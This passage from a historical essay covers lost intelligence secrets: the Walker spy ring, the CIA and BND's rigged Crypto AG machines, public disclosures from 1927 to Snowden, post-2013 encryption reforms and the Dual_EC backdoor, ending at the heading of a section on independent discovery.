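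After he retired, Walker offered to make more frequent deliveries, which would have given the KGB fresher keys, but his handlers refused. Heath found that they had pressed for regular deliveries at first, probably every two or three months, but wanted fewer from 1970. She suggests that by then the Soviets could read some KW-7 messages without the keys or had found another supplier. Neither is directly proven, and caution is a simpler explanation. Each drop brought Walker and a Soviet officer to the same stretch of road near Washington, where the FBI might be watching. The KGB evidently accepted delays in reading messages so that it could keep reading them for many years.

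The KGB was also careful to protect the operation within its own organisation. The FBI believed that no more than three people in the Soviet embassy knew about it at any one time. Walker's instructions for one drop in Maryland sent him along a winding route that would have taken four hours to drive in full.

### How much the Soviets read and what it was worth

A month after the arrests of May 1985, the US Navy's chief, Admiral James Watkins, said that the navy had the problem "bounded" and could move on, according to Smith. Vitaly Yurchenko, the KGB defector who also gave the FBI its lead to Pelton, soon cast doubt on this. He told his debriefers that Walker's information had enabled the KGB to decipher more than a million messages, and that a high KGB official had told him the operation would have been "devastating" to the United States in wartime.

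Later accounts repeat the figure of a million compromised messages, but Yurchenko seems to be its only source. According to the press report *Whitworth Receives 365 Years for Spying*, a Justice Department official cited him in an affidavit for Whitworth's sentencing. *Decade of the Spy* states the figure as fact in one passage and attributes it to Yurchenko in another. Yurchenko had not worked on the case. The KGB briefed him only after Walker's arrest, so that he could help find out what had gone wrong, and he was repeating what colleagues had told him about one of their greatest successes.

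A million messages over 17 years comes to about 160 a day, which is not absurd, and Yurchenko also spoke of "thousands" of people working on the material. Johnson notes that nobody has confirmed this, and he thinks an inefficient bureaucracy may have used only a fraction of what was available. Smith considers a million far too low an estimate of how many messages the Soviets could have read. Both may be right, because Johnson is writing about the messages the Soviets used and Smith about those the keys exposed.

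Some officials thought the loss could have won the Soviet Union a war because the navy depended so heavily on radio. Rear Admiral William Studeman, then director of naval intelligence, testified that almost all the information needed to command, supply and repair the armed forces passed over enciphered links. He thought the messages the Soviets read probably included ships' locations and plans, as well as the navy's own intelligence. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker.

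Smith's doubts about the tactical value of months-old messages are also reasonable, and Soviet behaviour during the Vietnam War gives them some support. Kalugin said that North Vietnam benefited from Walker's intelligence, and some observers believed that it received warnings of B-52 raids. Solomatin, who helped decide what the KGB gave to its allies, denied this and said that Moscow shared very little, and only in general terms, to avoid exposing Walker. Keys that arrived late would have done little to warn of a particular raid anyway, although patterns in old messages might have helped predict later raids.

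In a war between the superpowers, the Soviets could have changed the arrangement. Walker's first delivery shows he could get the following month's keys, which would have let the Soviet navy read orders as the Americans sent them. But someone would still have had to carry the keys to Moscow. In 1972 Walker had to fly from Vietnam to the United States to make a single drop, then rejoin his ship in Hong Kong. A short war might have ended before a spy at sea could deliver anything. If the war had lasted years, as the Battle of the Atlantic did, a spy at a headquarters on land might have done enormous harm. Whether the ring could have won a war therefore depends on how long the war lasted and where the spies were serving when it began.

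In peacetime, Smith argues, what the Soviets gradually learned about American technology and doctrine seems to have mattered most. Solomatin made a similar judgement almost ten years after the arrests, when he told the writer Pete Earley that Walker had helped the KGB understand over time "how your military actually thinks", particularly about missile submarines. A three-month-old message was almost as useful for that purpose as a new one.

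### How the ring ended

No cipher change or audit stopped Walker. His wife Barbara became suspicious when the family's money problems suddenly disappeared, and within a year of his first visit to the embassy she found a grocery bag full of classified documents. He admitted what he was doing and took her to a dead drop, although the KGB had warned him never to tell his family. They later divorced.

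In November 1984 her daughter Laura persuaded her to talk to the FBI. The agent who interviewed her noted that she was drinking vodka and could not explain why she had waited so long, and he recommended no further action. A month later a supervisor noticed the report in a routine check of inactive files and sent it to the Norfolk office. Agents there could not make sense of the jargon in Walker's navy personnel file, so they asked NSA to read it. NSA replied that if Walker was a spy, the United States had a big problem.

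The FBI opened an investigation in February 1985 and tapped Walker's telephones. On 19 May agents followed him to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package containing 127 classified documents from the carrier Nimitz. His son Michael, a sailor on the ship, had stolen them. The FBI arrested Walker at a motel early the next morning, more than 17 years after he began spying.

Whitworth had also come close to exposing Walker. In May 1984 he began writing anonymous letters to the FBI in San Francisco, signed "RUS", that hinted at a spy ring, but he lost his nerve and the FBI could not trace him. Walker had also tried to recruit Laura and had brought in Michael and his own brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor. At the start, only Walker and Barbara had known on the American side. By 1984 at least six people did. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of talking in a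 given year, the chance that somebody would talk would have risen from about 4 percent to 11 percent (1 − 0.98⁶). The real risks were neither equal nor independent, but each recruit who kept the material coming was also another person who could expose the ring.

At first, the KGB did not believe that Barbara had tipped off the FBI and wrongly suspected that a Western service had compromised a KGB officer. It briefed Yurchenko for the inquiry, and he then took the details to the Americans.

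The supply of new keys had probably stopped before the arrests. Whitworth still had material to sell after he left the navy in October 1983, but neither Michael nor Arthur worked with ciphers. His retirement might have ended most of the reading even if Barbara had kept quiet, because a thief's access lasts only while he stays in the right job or can find a replacement.

Afterwards, the government concentrated on the people who handled keys. Walter Deeley, NSA's head of communications security, brought back a special clearance for cipher work, with a lie-detector test that did not cover private life. He went ahead despite doubts about whether he had the authority. General William Odom, who became NSA's director in 1985, included better key management and protection against human spies among his ten priorities. The machines changed more slowly. The KG-84 replaced most KW-7s from 1988, but some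 KW-7s remained in service until 1992. With the thieves in prison, replacing the machines was less urgent if the Soviets had depended entirely on stolen keys, but the delay was dangerous if Heath is right that they could sometimes read messages without them.

### How Crypto AG's machines were weakened

The KGB had to keep stealing new keys to read new messages. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, avoided this by taking control of Crypto AG, a cipher machine manufacturer founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin. The National Security Archive describes an early "handshake deal" between Hagelin and the American cryptologist William Friedman. According to Crypto Museum, the two agencies each owned half of the company from 12 June 1970. They bought it through intermediaries, so its customers and nearly all its employees thought it was still independent. Dobson,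 Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, in *Operation Rubicon*, consider this secrecy essential to keeping the company's customers, who came from more than sixty countries.

An electronic cipher machine turns the customer's key into a long stream of characters and combines that stream with the message, much as a clerk adds the digits of a one-time pad. The stream cannot be truly random, because the receiving machine has to produce the same one, so it must be long and irregular enough that nobody can predict it. A rigged machine produces a stream that looks just as irregular as a secure one but contains a flaw known to the designer.

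One such flaw is early repetition. If the key stream starts again after 1,000 characters, a 3,000-character message uses the same stretch of key three times. An analyst can subtract one of these parts from another to remove the key, leaving the difference between two pieces of ordinary text. If a guessed word in one piece produces sensible text in the other, the guess is probably right. Soviet clerks had exposed their telegrams in a similar way when they used duplicate pages from one-time pads. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) describes how NSA saw that an electronic machine could seem to produce an endless random stream but repeat often enough for NSA's computers to find the pattern.

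A designer can also make many keys produce the same stream. Suppose the customer can choose from 2⁶⁴ keys, but a hidden relationship in the circuits limits those keys to 2⁴⁰ different streams. A computer testing a million possibilities a second would need about 585,000 years to try all the keys, but less than 13 days to try all the streams.

Both flaws are in the circuits, so they remain when the customer changes keys. They also remain when the customer replaces the machine with a new model from the same company. To detect either flaw, a customer would need skilled mathematicians and a full description of the algorithm, and governments with such resources were less likely to buy their machines abroad.

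### What the agencies read and the scares they survived

Crypto AG's clients included Iran, India and Pakistan, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Citing a secret CIA history that he and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained, Miller reports that in the 1980s the company's machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that NSA decoded. The Americans could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's intercepted messages, and the CIA thought the share would have been in single digits if Iran had used machines that had not been rigged. The CIA was describing its own success, but it wrote the history for internal use and included many of the operation's embarrassments.

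In 1977 the NSA complained that diplomatic messages from Syria had suddenly become unreadable. Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto AG, had been travelling to Damascus to handle complaints about the machines and had apparently fixed their weaknesses without permission. The company's chief executive, who knew about the CIA, fired him. According to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, a reprint of part of Miller's article, the CIA was furious at the firing because Frutiger had worked out the secret and would have been safer on the payroll. Keeping the staff ignorant prevented leaks, but it also meant that a conscientious employee might fix the weaknesses.

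A greater danger came from the White House. On 5 April 1986 a bomb exploded at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. Nine days later, as American aircraft attacked Libya, President Reagan told the public that Tripoli had sent its embassy in East Berlin orders for an attack, and that the embassy had reported success the next day. Anyone listening could infer that the Americans were reading Libyan diplomatic messages. Press leaks followed, and the heads of the CIA and NSA threatened to prosecute news organisations. Johnson blames the administration's habit of using intelligence for foreign policy regardless of the risk to the source.

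Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG's machines. But Reagan had not said how the United States got the messages, and a Libyan cipher clerk paid by the Americans could equally have supplied them. Miller writes that Iran became more suspicious but did not act until 1992.

In March of that year Iran arrested Hans Buehler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, in Tehran and questioned him for nine months about whether the company was working for Western intelligence. He could not tell them because he did not know. The company paid a million dollars, secretly supplied by the BND, for his release. Buehler came home convinced that the Iranians knew something he did not, and he began talking to journalists. Former employees supported his suspicions, and in December 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that NSA had rigged the machines.

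Several governments suspended or cancelled contracts after the Buehler affair, but Iran, which had the best grounds for suspicion, soon resumed buying. The BND feared exposure and sold its share, leaving the CIA as sole owner from 30 June 1994. According to The Daily Beast, the CIA kept the company until it sold the assets in 2018, more than twenty years after the operation's first serious press exposure. Miller and his German and Swiss colleagues revealed the full story in February 2020.

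### Why customers stayed

As with the German navy in 1941, every warning to Crypto AG's customers had an innocent explanation, and the company was there to provide it. Customers with few experts of their own had to rely on the company for security advice even when they suspected it. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. According to Miller, Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician secretly working with the CIA, to Buenos Aires. He told the Argentines that the Americans had probably broken an old voice scrambler, but that Argentina's main cipher machine was still unbreakable. Argentina kept buying from the company.

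Switzerland's neutrality made that advice easier to believe. A government that distrusted Washington would have been unlikely to buy cipher machines from an American company, but a Swiss company seemed impartial. Switching suppliers would also have been expensive, because a foreign ministry would have had to replace the machines in every embassy at about the same time and retrain its clerks.

Switching to another supplier might have been no safer. Documents from the BND indicate that the agency also had influence over Mils Electronic, an Austrian maker of cipher equipment, and in 1982 the Dutch navy was breaking ciphers from machines made by Datotek, an American company. A suspicious government could have built its own machines, but amateur designers make mistakes, which might have let its neighbours as well as the Americans read its messages.

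Some Crypto AG customers may have worried more about their neighbours than about NSA. India and Pakistan had more to fear from each other, and a machine with a flaw known only in Washington and Bonn could still keep one country's messages secret from the other. This would make staying with Crypto AG a reasonable choice even for a government with doubts. The choice was riskier than it looked because, according to the CIA history, at least two foreign countries, and "possibly as many as five or six", were reading the messages.

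The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they distrusted its Western connections and had the mathematicians to make their own machines. The agencies could therefore use their longest-lasting codebreaking advantage against their main opponents only indirectly, by reading what other governments wrote about them.

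## Public disclosure from the 1920s to Snowden

Publication reaches every target at once, along with engineers and companies that a spy would not think to warn. The codebreakers also know immediately that they have been exposed, whereas the Americans argued for years about why they had lost access to Soviet systems in 1948. Few secrets remain useful for long after publication. Crypto AG was a rare exception, and kept selling cipher machines for more than twenty years after the Baltimore Sun reported that NSA had rigged them.

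### Soviet telegrams in the House of Commons, 1927

On 12 May 1927 police raided Arcos, a Soviet trading company in London, looking for a missing official document, which they did not find. Twelve days later the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told Parliament that he intended to break off diplomatic relations, and he read out Soviet telegrams to justify the decision (Hansard, 1927). The Soviet chargé d'affaires had publicly denied that Mikhail Borodin, an adviser to the Chinese Nationalists, worked for Moscow. Baldwin answered with a telegram in which the Soviet government told its envoy in Peking that Borodin would take orders directly from Moscow. While reading another telegram, Baldwin remarked that one word was missing. A stolen copy of the original would probably have been complete, so the gap strongly suggested that Britain was solving intercepted messages.

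The chargé denied that anyone at his embassy had sent or received such telegrams, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, but Moscow knew the denial was false. McKay (1997), in *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941*, writes that the Soviet Union switched to one-time pads for its diplomatic messages and that Britain could no longer read them. Tiltman, who was then working on Soviet messages in India, dates the first pads to 1928 in *Experiences 1920-1939*. The change therefore took at most about a year and a half.

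The new pads broke the rule that a key should be used only once. The smaller pad held 275 digits, but a clerk could use it for a message of up to 550 digits by going through it twice. Clerks read alternate lines in opposite directions, and a pad had 11 lines, so the second pass ran backwards over the first. Tiltman and his colleagues could still read almost nothing except one or two messages with a very predictable form.

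Britain had given away its access before. In 1923 it used decrypts in a protest to the Soviet foreign minister, and Boksa writes that the Russians then adopted a new type of cipher, which took the British several months to diagnose. Tiltman also remembers that long additive keys appeared that year and delayed him for months. But he describes six new or altered Soviet systems between late 1920 and the spring of 1922, so the Soviet Union was already changing its ciphers often. The change after 1927 stands out because the codebreakers could not solve the new system.

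Alastair Denniston, who headed Britain's codebreaking school, was appalled by the government's behaviour in both years, according to Bletchley Park. Boksa quotes his remark that ministers had thought it "necessary to compromise our work beyond question". The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls the publication counter-productive. Moscow did not protect all its communications, however, and from 1930 Tiltman could read messages on the secret radio network of the Comintern, the Soviet-led organisation of foreign communist parties.

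Germany also received proof in 1927 that Britain had read its messages. NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* describes how Admiral Reginald Hall, the retired head of British naval intelligence, showed more than 10,000 decrypts from the First World War to Amos Peaslee, an American lawyer seeking damages for German sabotage in the United States. Peaslee copied 264 of them, and the German government received the copies in March 1927. Within weeks, according to NSA, the German army and foreign ministry began urgent programmes that led to the plugboard on Enigma and a large increase in one-time pads.

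Despite the timing, Peaslee's decrypts probably only hastened a reform that had other causes. Winston Churchill had already described Britain's use of a captured German naval codebook in *The World Crisis* (1923), and the German navy had adopted Enigma in 1926. NSA adds that nothing unusual appeared in German traffic at the time. The British could not have noticed the loss until years later, when they failed to read the networks that used the improved systems.

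### Yardley's book and Japan, 1931

Herbert Yardley ran a small American codebreaking bureau in New York until the State Department stopped funding it in 1929. According to the NSA, he had a family to support and no right to another government job, so he sold his story to the *Saturday Evening Post* and then turned it into a book, *The American Black Chamber* (1931).

According to American Heritage's *Tales From The Black Chambers*, Herbert Yardley revealed that his bureau had read more than 10,000 diplomatic telegrams from nine countries during the First World War. He also explained how he had solved Japan's diplomatic cipher before the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. Japan was demanding a fleet seven-tenths the size of the American one, but the telegrams showed that it would settle for six-tenths, so the American negotiators only had to wait for it to concede.

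The US government denounced the book, partly because it showed that the bureau had read the messages of friendly countries, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). NSA's *Herbert Yardley* (2018) states that some nations changed their codes because of the book. AirVectors, a hobbyist's website, states that Japan did so quickly, but gives no date and cites no document.

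Japan introduced a cipher machine for its diplomats during the 1930s, which the Americans called Red. NSA's *Pre-1952 Historical Timeline* dates the US Army's first translation of a Red message to February 1937, more than five and a half years after Yardley's book. The book does not explain the whole delay. The machine's Japanese name, Type 91, refers to the year 1931, so engineers were probably working on it before anyone in Tokyo had read Yardley. The Americans had also closed their bureau, and the army started again in 1930 with a handful of beginners, who would have needed years to catch up even if Japan had changed nothing.

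Yardley's disclosures had less effect on the theft of ciphers. The Naval History and Heritage Command describes how the US Navy later "borrowed" ciphers and keys from a Japanese consulate, sometimes before they came into use. These covered every current diplomatic system except the two machines. With access to the consulate, the Navy could keep up with changes to the manual ciphers.

### The Chicago Tribune and Midway, 1942

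In the spring of 1942 American codebreakers learned that Japan was preparing a major attack on a place it called AF. According to American Heritage, the navy checked whether AF was Midway by telling its base there to report in plain language that its water-distillation system had broken down. A few days later the Japanese sent a message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz moved three aircraft carriers into position and defeated a much larger fleet.

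On 7 June 1942, as the Battle of Midway ended, the Chicago Tribune reported that the US navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance, and listed the Japanese ships by name. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had seen a copy of a dispatch from Nimitz while travelling home on a navy transport. His article did not mention codebreaking, but a careful Japanese reader could have worked out that the list must have come from decrypts. The government asked a grand jury to indict the paper. In August the jury declined, after the navy refused to let witnesses explain the codebreaking in court.

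The Japanese navy introduced new editions of its main code, which the Americans called JN-25, in late May and mid-August. The May change came before the Tribune article, so only the August change can have been a reaction to it. Some American naval officers thought it was. The timing fits, but the American landing on Guadalcanal on 7 August also gave Japan an obvious reason to worry about captured codebooks. Nobody has produced a Japanese document that connects the August change with the article.

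Japan's later behaviour also suggests that it did not change the code because it knew the old one had been broken. The August edition, like its predecessor, was a codebook with additive key, and the Americans were eventually able to read it. On 31 August Congressman Elmer Holland said in the House that the navy had broken the Japanese code, and this too produced no visible overhaul. In April 1943 American fighters shot down Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto after a decrypted message revealed his flight plan. The prosecution probably created a greater risk than the article, because it kept the story in the news for two months.

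### What Snowden's documents exposed

The Guardian published the first article based on Snowden's documents on 6 June 2013. It revealed a secret court order for the telephone records of millions of Americans. Later articles described taps on communications cables, tools for breaking into computers, and PRISM, which collected users' data from American technology companies under legal orders. PRISM had stayed secret for six years, and that period later helped to calibrate a model of how long conspiracies last.

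Baldwin had read out particular messages, from which Moscow could identify which cipher had been broken, whereas Snowden's documents mostly described methods. In 2013 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier spent a week in Rio de Janeiro helping the journalist Glenn Greenwald to interpret them. *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues, 2023) includes his recollections. Most of what Schneier saw was banal, such as weekly reports and slides from meetings. NSA kept its most sensitive facts, including the real names of cooperating companies and the details of software flaws, in a separate compartment, and almost none of that material appeared in the files. The newspapers also held back material that they thought would do serious harm.

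A target who read the newspapers could learn that NSA collected a certain kind of message, but usually not whether it had collected his own. He might switch to another service anyway. But the companies whose networks NSA had tapped could change the protection for hundreds of millions of users without the users having to do anything.

### How watched people responded

Ordinary users changed their behavior a little. The Pew Research Center found in *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015) that 30 percent of American adults had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, such as changing privacy settings or avoiding certain apps. Few of these steps would have hindered NSA. Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that the number of people reading Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by 20 to 30 percent after June 2013, depending on the measure. This drop may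 be bad for public debate, but we can learn little about intelligence from it because hardly any of these readers can have been targets.

Some governments also took precautions. In July 2013 the Russian service that guards the Kremlin was reportedly buying typewriters. Russian officials already used paper for sensitive documents, so the order may have had more to do with that habit than with any new fear.

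The sharpest disagreement concerns terrorists. In November 2013 Sir Iain Lobban, the head of GCHQ, told a parliamentary committee that over five months his agency had seen some of its targets discuss Snowden's revelations almost daily. He said groups in the Middle East and South Asia were talking about the communications software they used and what they might use instead, and he offered to give details in private. Discussing a change does not mean the groups made it, but Lobban was describing intercepted conversations that no outside researcher could see.

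The security firm Flashpoint tried to measure the effect from public evidence in *Measuring the Impact of the Snowden Leaks on the Use of Encryption by Online Jihadists* (2014). Its analysts searched jihadist forums and propaganda to see when supporters released encryption tools and how often they discussed them. They found no marked increase after June 2013. Jihadists had been distributing the encryption program Asrar al-Mujahideen since 2007, and Flashpoint judged that the methods behind the newer tools had not changed much either.

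Recorded Future, another security firm, reached the opposite conclusion in *How Al-Qaeda Uses Encryption Post-Snowden* (2014). It gave weight to the number and timing of releases, as three jihadist organisations had each brought out a new tool within about six months of the first articles. Flashpoint looked at much the same events and saw a continuation of work that had begun years earlier. Three releases are too few to settle the matter, and the spread of smartphones may explain one of them, a tool for mobile phones.

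Neither firm could tell whether any plotters used the tools, or whether the NSA could read their messages. An encryption program written by a small group of jihadists may contain mistakes that a professional would avoid, and it makes its users conspicuous. Switching from ordinary email to such a program might therefore have helped the agencies, while switching to a well-designed service with a billion users would have hurt them.

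A more specific leak may have done faster damage than Snowden's. In August 2013 American news organisations reported that the United States had intercepted communications between two al-Qaeda leaders, Ayman al-Zawahiri and Nasir al-Wuhayshi. The New York Times wrote the following month that use of a major communications channel had dropped sharply after the reports. Its official sources considered the effect more immediate than anything they had seen from Snowden's documents. The leak resembled Baldwin's disclosure because two particular people could learn from it that their communications had been intercepted.

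### How companies closed the gaps

In 2013 much of the world's private communication crossed the Internet unencrypted, so anyone with access to a cable could copy and read it without breaking any codes. Bellovin, in his essay for Farrell and colleagues, notes that the encryption standards were old and lacked only adoption.

The clearest case is the traffic between the companies' own data centres. Google and Yahoo copied data between their centres over private lines without encrypting it. Google already encrypted much of the traffic between its users and its servers, while Yahoo did not encrypt webmail by default until January 2014. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that NSA and GCHQ were tapping the private lines. Ben Wizner, Snowden's lawyer, later said the agencies had found the few places where data travelled unencrypted and were "siphoning it off", according to Slashdot's *10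 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?*. Yahoo encrypted the links between its data centres by the end of March 2014, and Microsoft promised to do the same by the end of 2014.

This ended one method of collection, but under PRISM the government could still order an American company to hand over a user's messages, because the company held them in readable form on its servers. The agencies lost more when companies adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys and the company cannot read the messages. WhatsApp finished introducing it for about a billion users in April 2016. From then on, neither a cable tap nor a court order to the company would produce the text of a message, though the agencies could still learn who had written to whom or break into one of the phones.

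The companies had a commercial reason to act, since foreign customers might leave an American service that seemed to work for NSA. Their staff also sided with Snowden. Peter Swire, who sat on President Obama's review group on surveillance, writes in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that nobody he met in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 percent of its employees would. The comparison is part of his wider argument that secrets now last less long. Wizner thinks that officials, speaking off the record, would name the companies' reduced cooperation as the biggest effect of the disclosures.

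Encryption then spread across the web. HTTPS, the protected version of the protocol that carries web pages, hides a page's content from anyone intercepting the connection and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. In early 2014 roughly 30 percent of the pages that Firefox users opened came over HTTPS. Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates, reported in 2020 that the share had risen from 58 percent in June 2017 to 81 percent. Google's figures for Chrome are higher. In October 2025 Google put the share at 30 to 45 percent in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020, with little change since.

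Email between servers changed just as much. Farrell, a former security director at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recalls that most of it was unencrypted in 2013. Ten years later, servers encrypted more than 90 percent of it. This encryption protects mail only as it moves between servers, so the provider at either end can still read it.

### How engineers redesigned the protocols

The IETF, which writes the technical standards that let computers on the Internet exchange data, held a crowded session on the revelations in November 2013. In May 2014 it published a short policy document, RFC 7258, which declares that "pervasive monitoring is a technical attack" and that designers should counter it where possible. The final discussion ran to more than 1,000 emails. Most participants agreed with the message, but some objected to making it official policy. Working groups have since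 cited the document to justify adding security to many other standards.

The engineers wanted to reduce both the readable text on the network and the fixed labels by which an observer could follow a device. Farrell's account covers several changes of each kind:

| What an observer could see in 2013 | What engineers did about it |
|---|---|
| The names of the websites a user looked up | New standards for encrypting these lookups |
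| Parts of the opening exchange between browser and website | TLS 1.3 encrypts more of it, and later work aims to hide the site's name as well |
| Mail passing between servers | Wider encryption, and a standard that stops an attacker from switching it off |
| A permanent hardware address on each telephone or laptop | Addresses that change at random |

TLS is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. Its version 1.3, finished in 2018, also removed an old method of agreeing keys, in which the browser chose a secret and sent it encrypted with the website's public key. An agency could record the connection, obtain the website's private key years later by theft or court order, and read everything it had stored. In TLS 1.3 the two sides normally create a temporary secret for each connection and delete it afterwards, so a stolen private key can't decrypt recordings of earlier connections. Like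 the Soviet cipher changes of 1948, TLS 1.3 cannot protect traffic recorded before it was adopted, but it makes what an agency records today much less likely to become readable later.

Engineers tried to design encryption for MPLS, a system that carries traffic within large networks, but gave up because few people were interested and another method was already in use. Network operators resisted encrypting website lookups, partly because they used the lookups to block material harmful to children.

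### The Dual_EC generator

One disclosure concerned a weakness that NSA had placed in Dual_EC_DRBG, a public standard for generating random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had approved. Encryption needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Such points can be multiplied by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the product.

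At each step the generator calculates a secret number r. It releases most of the digits of rQ as random output, and uses rP to make its next secret number. Suppose the person who chose the points had first picked a number d and set P = dQ. That person can reconstruct rQ from the output and multiply it by d:

d × rQ = r × dQ = rP

This gives the next internal state and, from it, all later output, which looks random to everyone else. On the usual curve, the generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but a computer can test all 65,536 possibilities almost instantly.

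Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. Schneier wrote that NIST and NSA needed to explain themselves, and Bellovin assigned his students reading on the subject. Yet the generator remained an approved standard for six more years. Nobody could prove that anyone knew d, because whoever generated the points had never shown how they did it. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that NSA had tampered with a major standard. The reports did not name Dual_EC, but experts immediately connected them to it. NIST advised against using the generator within days and dropped it from its recommendations in April 2014.

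The mathematics had been public since 2007, and Snowden added evidence of intent. A published document from inside the agency was much harder to dismiss than a theorem about what someone might have done, or the warnings Crypto AG's customers had received.

The case also shows that another party can take over such a weakness. Juniper, a large maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC in some products with its own constant. In 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in those products, and researchers discovered that someone had replaced Juniper's constant with a different one. Whoever replaced it could have generated the new constant with a known d and read customers' traffic. Bellovin asks whether NSA, another government or an intruder was responsible for the constants, and notes that nobody is saying.

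### How much would have happened anyway

Many of these changes were under way before June 2013. Gmail had used HTTPS by default since 2010. The Washington Post reported in September 2013 that Google had decided in 2012 to encrypt the links between its data centres, and had brought the work forward after the first Snowden articles. The organisation behind Let's Encrypt was founded in May 2013. According to Farrell, engineers started work on TLS 1.3 mainly because researchers had found a series of attacks on earlier versions. He describes only the effort to encrypt more of the opening exchange as a fairly direct result of the revelations.

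The web's encryption rate also rose most between 2015 and 2020, years after the first Snowden articles. Free certificates removed a cost that had kept small websites from using HTTPS. Google began favouring encrypted sites in search results in 2014, and Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites "not secure" in 2018. The revelations made these measures easier to defend, but the theft of passwords over public wireless networks was enough to justify them all.

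Snowden's revelations probably did more to spread encryption where it brought little commercial benefit. Badii, a researcher on Internet governance, thinks that encrypting website lookups would have seemed too expensive or unnecessary before 2013. She doubts that anyone can trace all the later protocols to Snowden, but credits the revelations with speeding up decisions that engineers had been putting off. Similarly, ordinary criminals could not tap the links between data centres, so encrypting those links became urgent only after the discovery that governments were tapping them.

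James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, put a number on this acceleration in April 2016. He said that the revelations had brought the spread of commercial encryption forward by seven years. Asked where the figure came from, he cited NSA and explained that what it had forecast three years earlier for seven years ahead had already arrived. Taken literally, that is a smaller gain. A forecast made in 2013 for 2020 that came true in 2016 was four years early:

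2020 − 2016 = 4 years

Clapper may have expressed himself badly, and NSA may have calculated the figure differently. The agency has not published the forecast, so it is unclear whether it covered websites, messaging apps or the traffic of particular targets. A forecast also cannot separate Snowden's effect from that of other developments NSA failed to foresee, such as free certificates. The seven years are best understood as an official estimate of how far off NSA's expectations were.

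### The dispute over damage

The strongest official criticism of Snowden came from the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives. In September 2016 it published a summary of a two-year investigation, which all its members had endorsed. The committee accused Snowden of taking 1.5 million documents and causing tremendous damage to national security. It said most of the documents concerned defence programmes of great interest to America's adversaries and had nothing to do with privacy.

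Barton Gellman, who had reported on the documents for the Washington Post, soon found several errors in the summary, including the claim that Snowden had left army training because of shin splints, when he had broken his legs. These errors weaken the case for accepting the classified findings on trust, though they do not disprove them, because the committee got wrong some of the few claims that outsiders could check. The committee released a longer version that December, but officials had blacked out most of the section on damage, and the readable parts were mostly about Snowden's character and career.

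The number of documents is also a poor measure of harm. Investigators knew what Snowden had been able to copy, but journalists published only a small fraction of it, and the rest did damage only if another government obtained it. In an assessment partly made public in 2014, the Defense Intelligence Agency called the scope of the compromise "staggering". The agency assumed that everything Snowden had touched was lost. That assumption is sensible for deciding which operations to protect, but it gives the largest possible loss rather than a likely one.

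Officials disagreed about how much damage the disclosures had done. Admiral Michael Rogers, who became NSA's director in 2014, said that June that terrorist groups had changed their methods because of them. But he also said that nobody had heard him claim that the sky was falling. He was well placed to know, though as a new director he may also have wanted to reassure his staff and the companies whose help he needed.

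Schneier doubts that NSA lost much in the long run. In 2023 he wrote that the agency had cancelled a few programmes and become more open about defence, but was no less aggressive in its surveillance. Bellovin argues that it could recover because spies who cannot break strong encryption can attack the computers on which people write and read their messages. Software security has improved much less than encryption, as the daily reports of ransomware show. However, neither man has access to NSA's current results. Attacking computers also does not fully replace tapping cables, because a tap collects from millions of people at once, while each intrusion takes effort and may alert its victim.

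### What the classified record hides

To measure the damage, a researcher would need a list of what the agencies could read in May 2013 and the date on which each source was lost. The researcher would also need the normal rate of loss, because targets change telephones and software all the time. If an agency normally loses 10 percent of its sources every three months and lost 16 percent in the three months after the first articles, Snowden could be responsible for about 6 percentage points of that loss. The agency would also have to subtract any sources it recovered later. None of the actual figures is public for either NSA or GCHQ.

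Secrecy also hides the opposite kind of loss, in which targets go silent. Lobban's intercepted conversations came from people who were still talking where GCHQ could hear them. A target who had taken the warning seriously would have disappeared from GCHQ's view, and his silence could equally mean that he had been killed, arrested or persuaded to give up. Researchers who rely on public forums have a similar problem, since the most careful plotters are the least likely to discuss their software there.

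It is also unknown whether Russia or China obtained the unpublished documents or already had similar material. Snowden has said that he took none of the documents to Russia. Schneier assumed in 2013 that several major governments had copied Greenwald's files, which were stored on ordinary computers, but he offered no proof. He also thought it almost certain that someone had secretly taken similar material from NSA before. If he is right, some of the most capable targets were warned before the newspapers published their stories, which mainly informed everyone else.

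By 2023 Snowden's documents were a poor guide to NSA's abilities, since most dated from 2012 or before. In 2016 and 2017 the agency had suffered a leak that Schneier considers worse, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which he identifies as Russian, published NSA's hacking tools. Anyone could download and use these tools, while Snowden's documents had described what the agency could do.

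## Independent discovery and models of how long a secret lasts

A state can lose a secret method even if nobody leaks it, because someone else may work it out. GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. By then American academics had been publishing about it for more than twenty years, and web browsers were using it to protect credit-card payments.

### Two discoveries that people made twice

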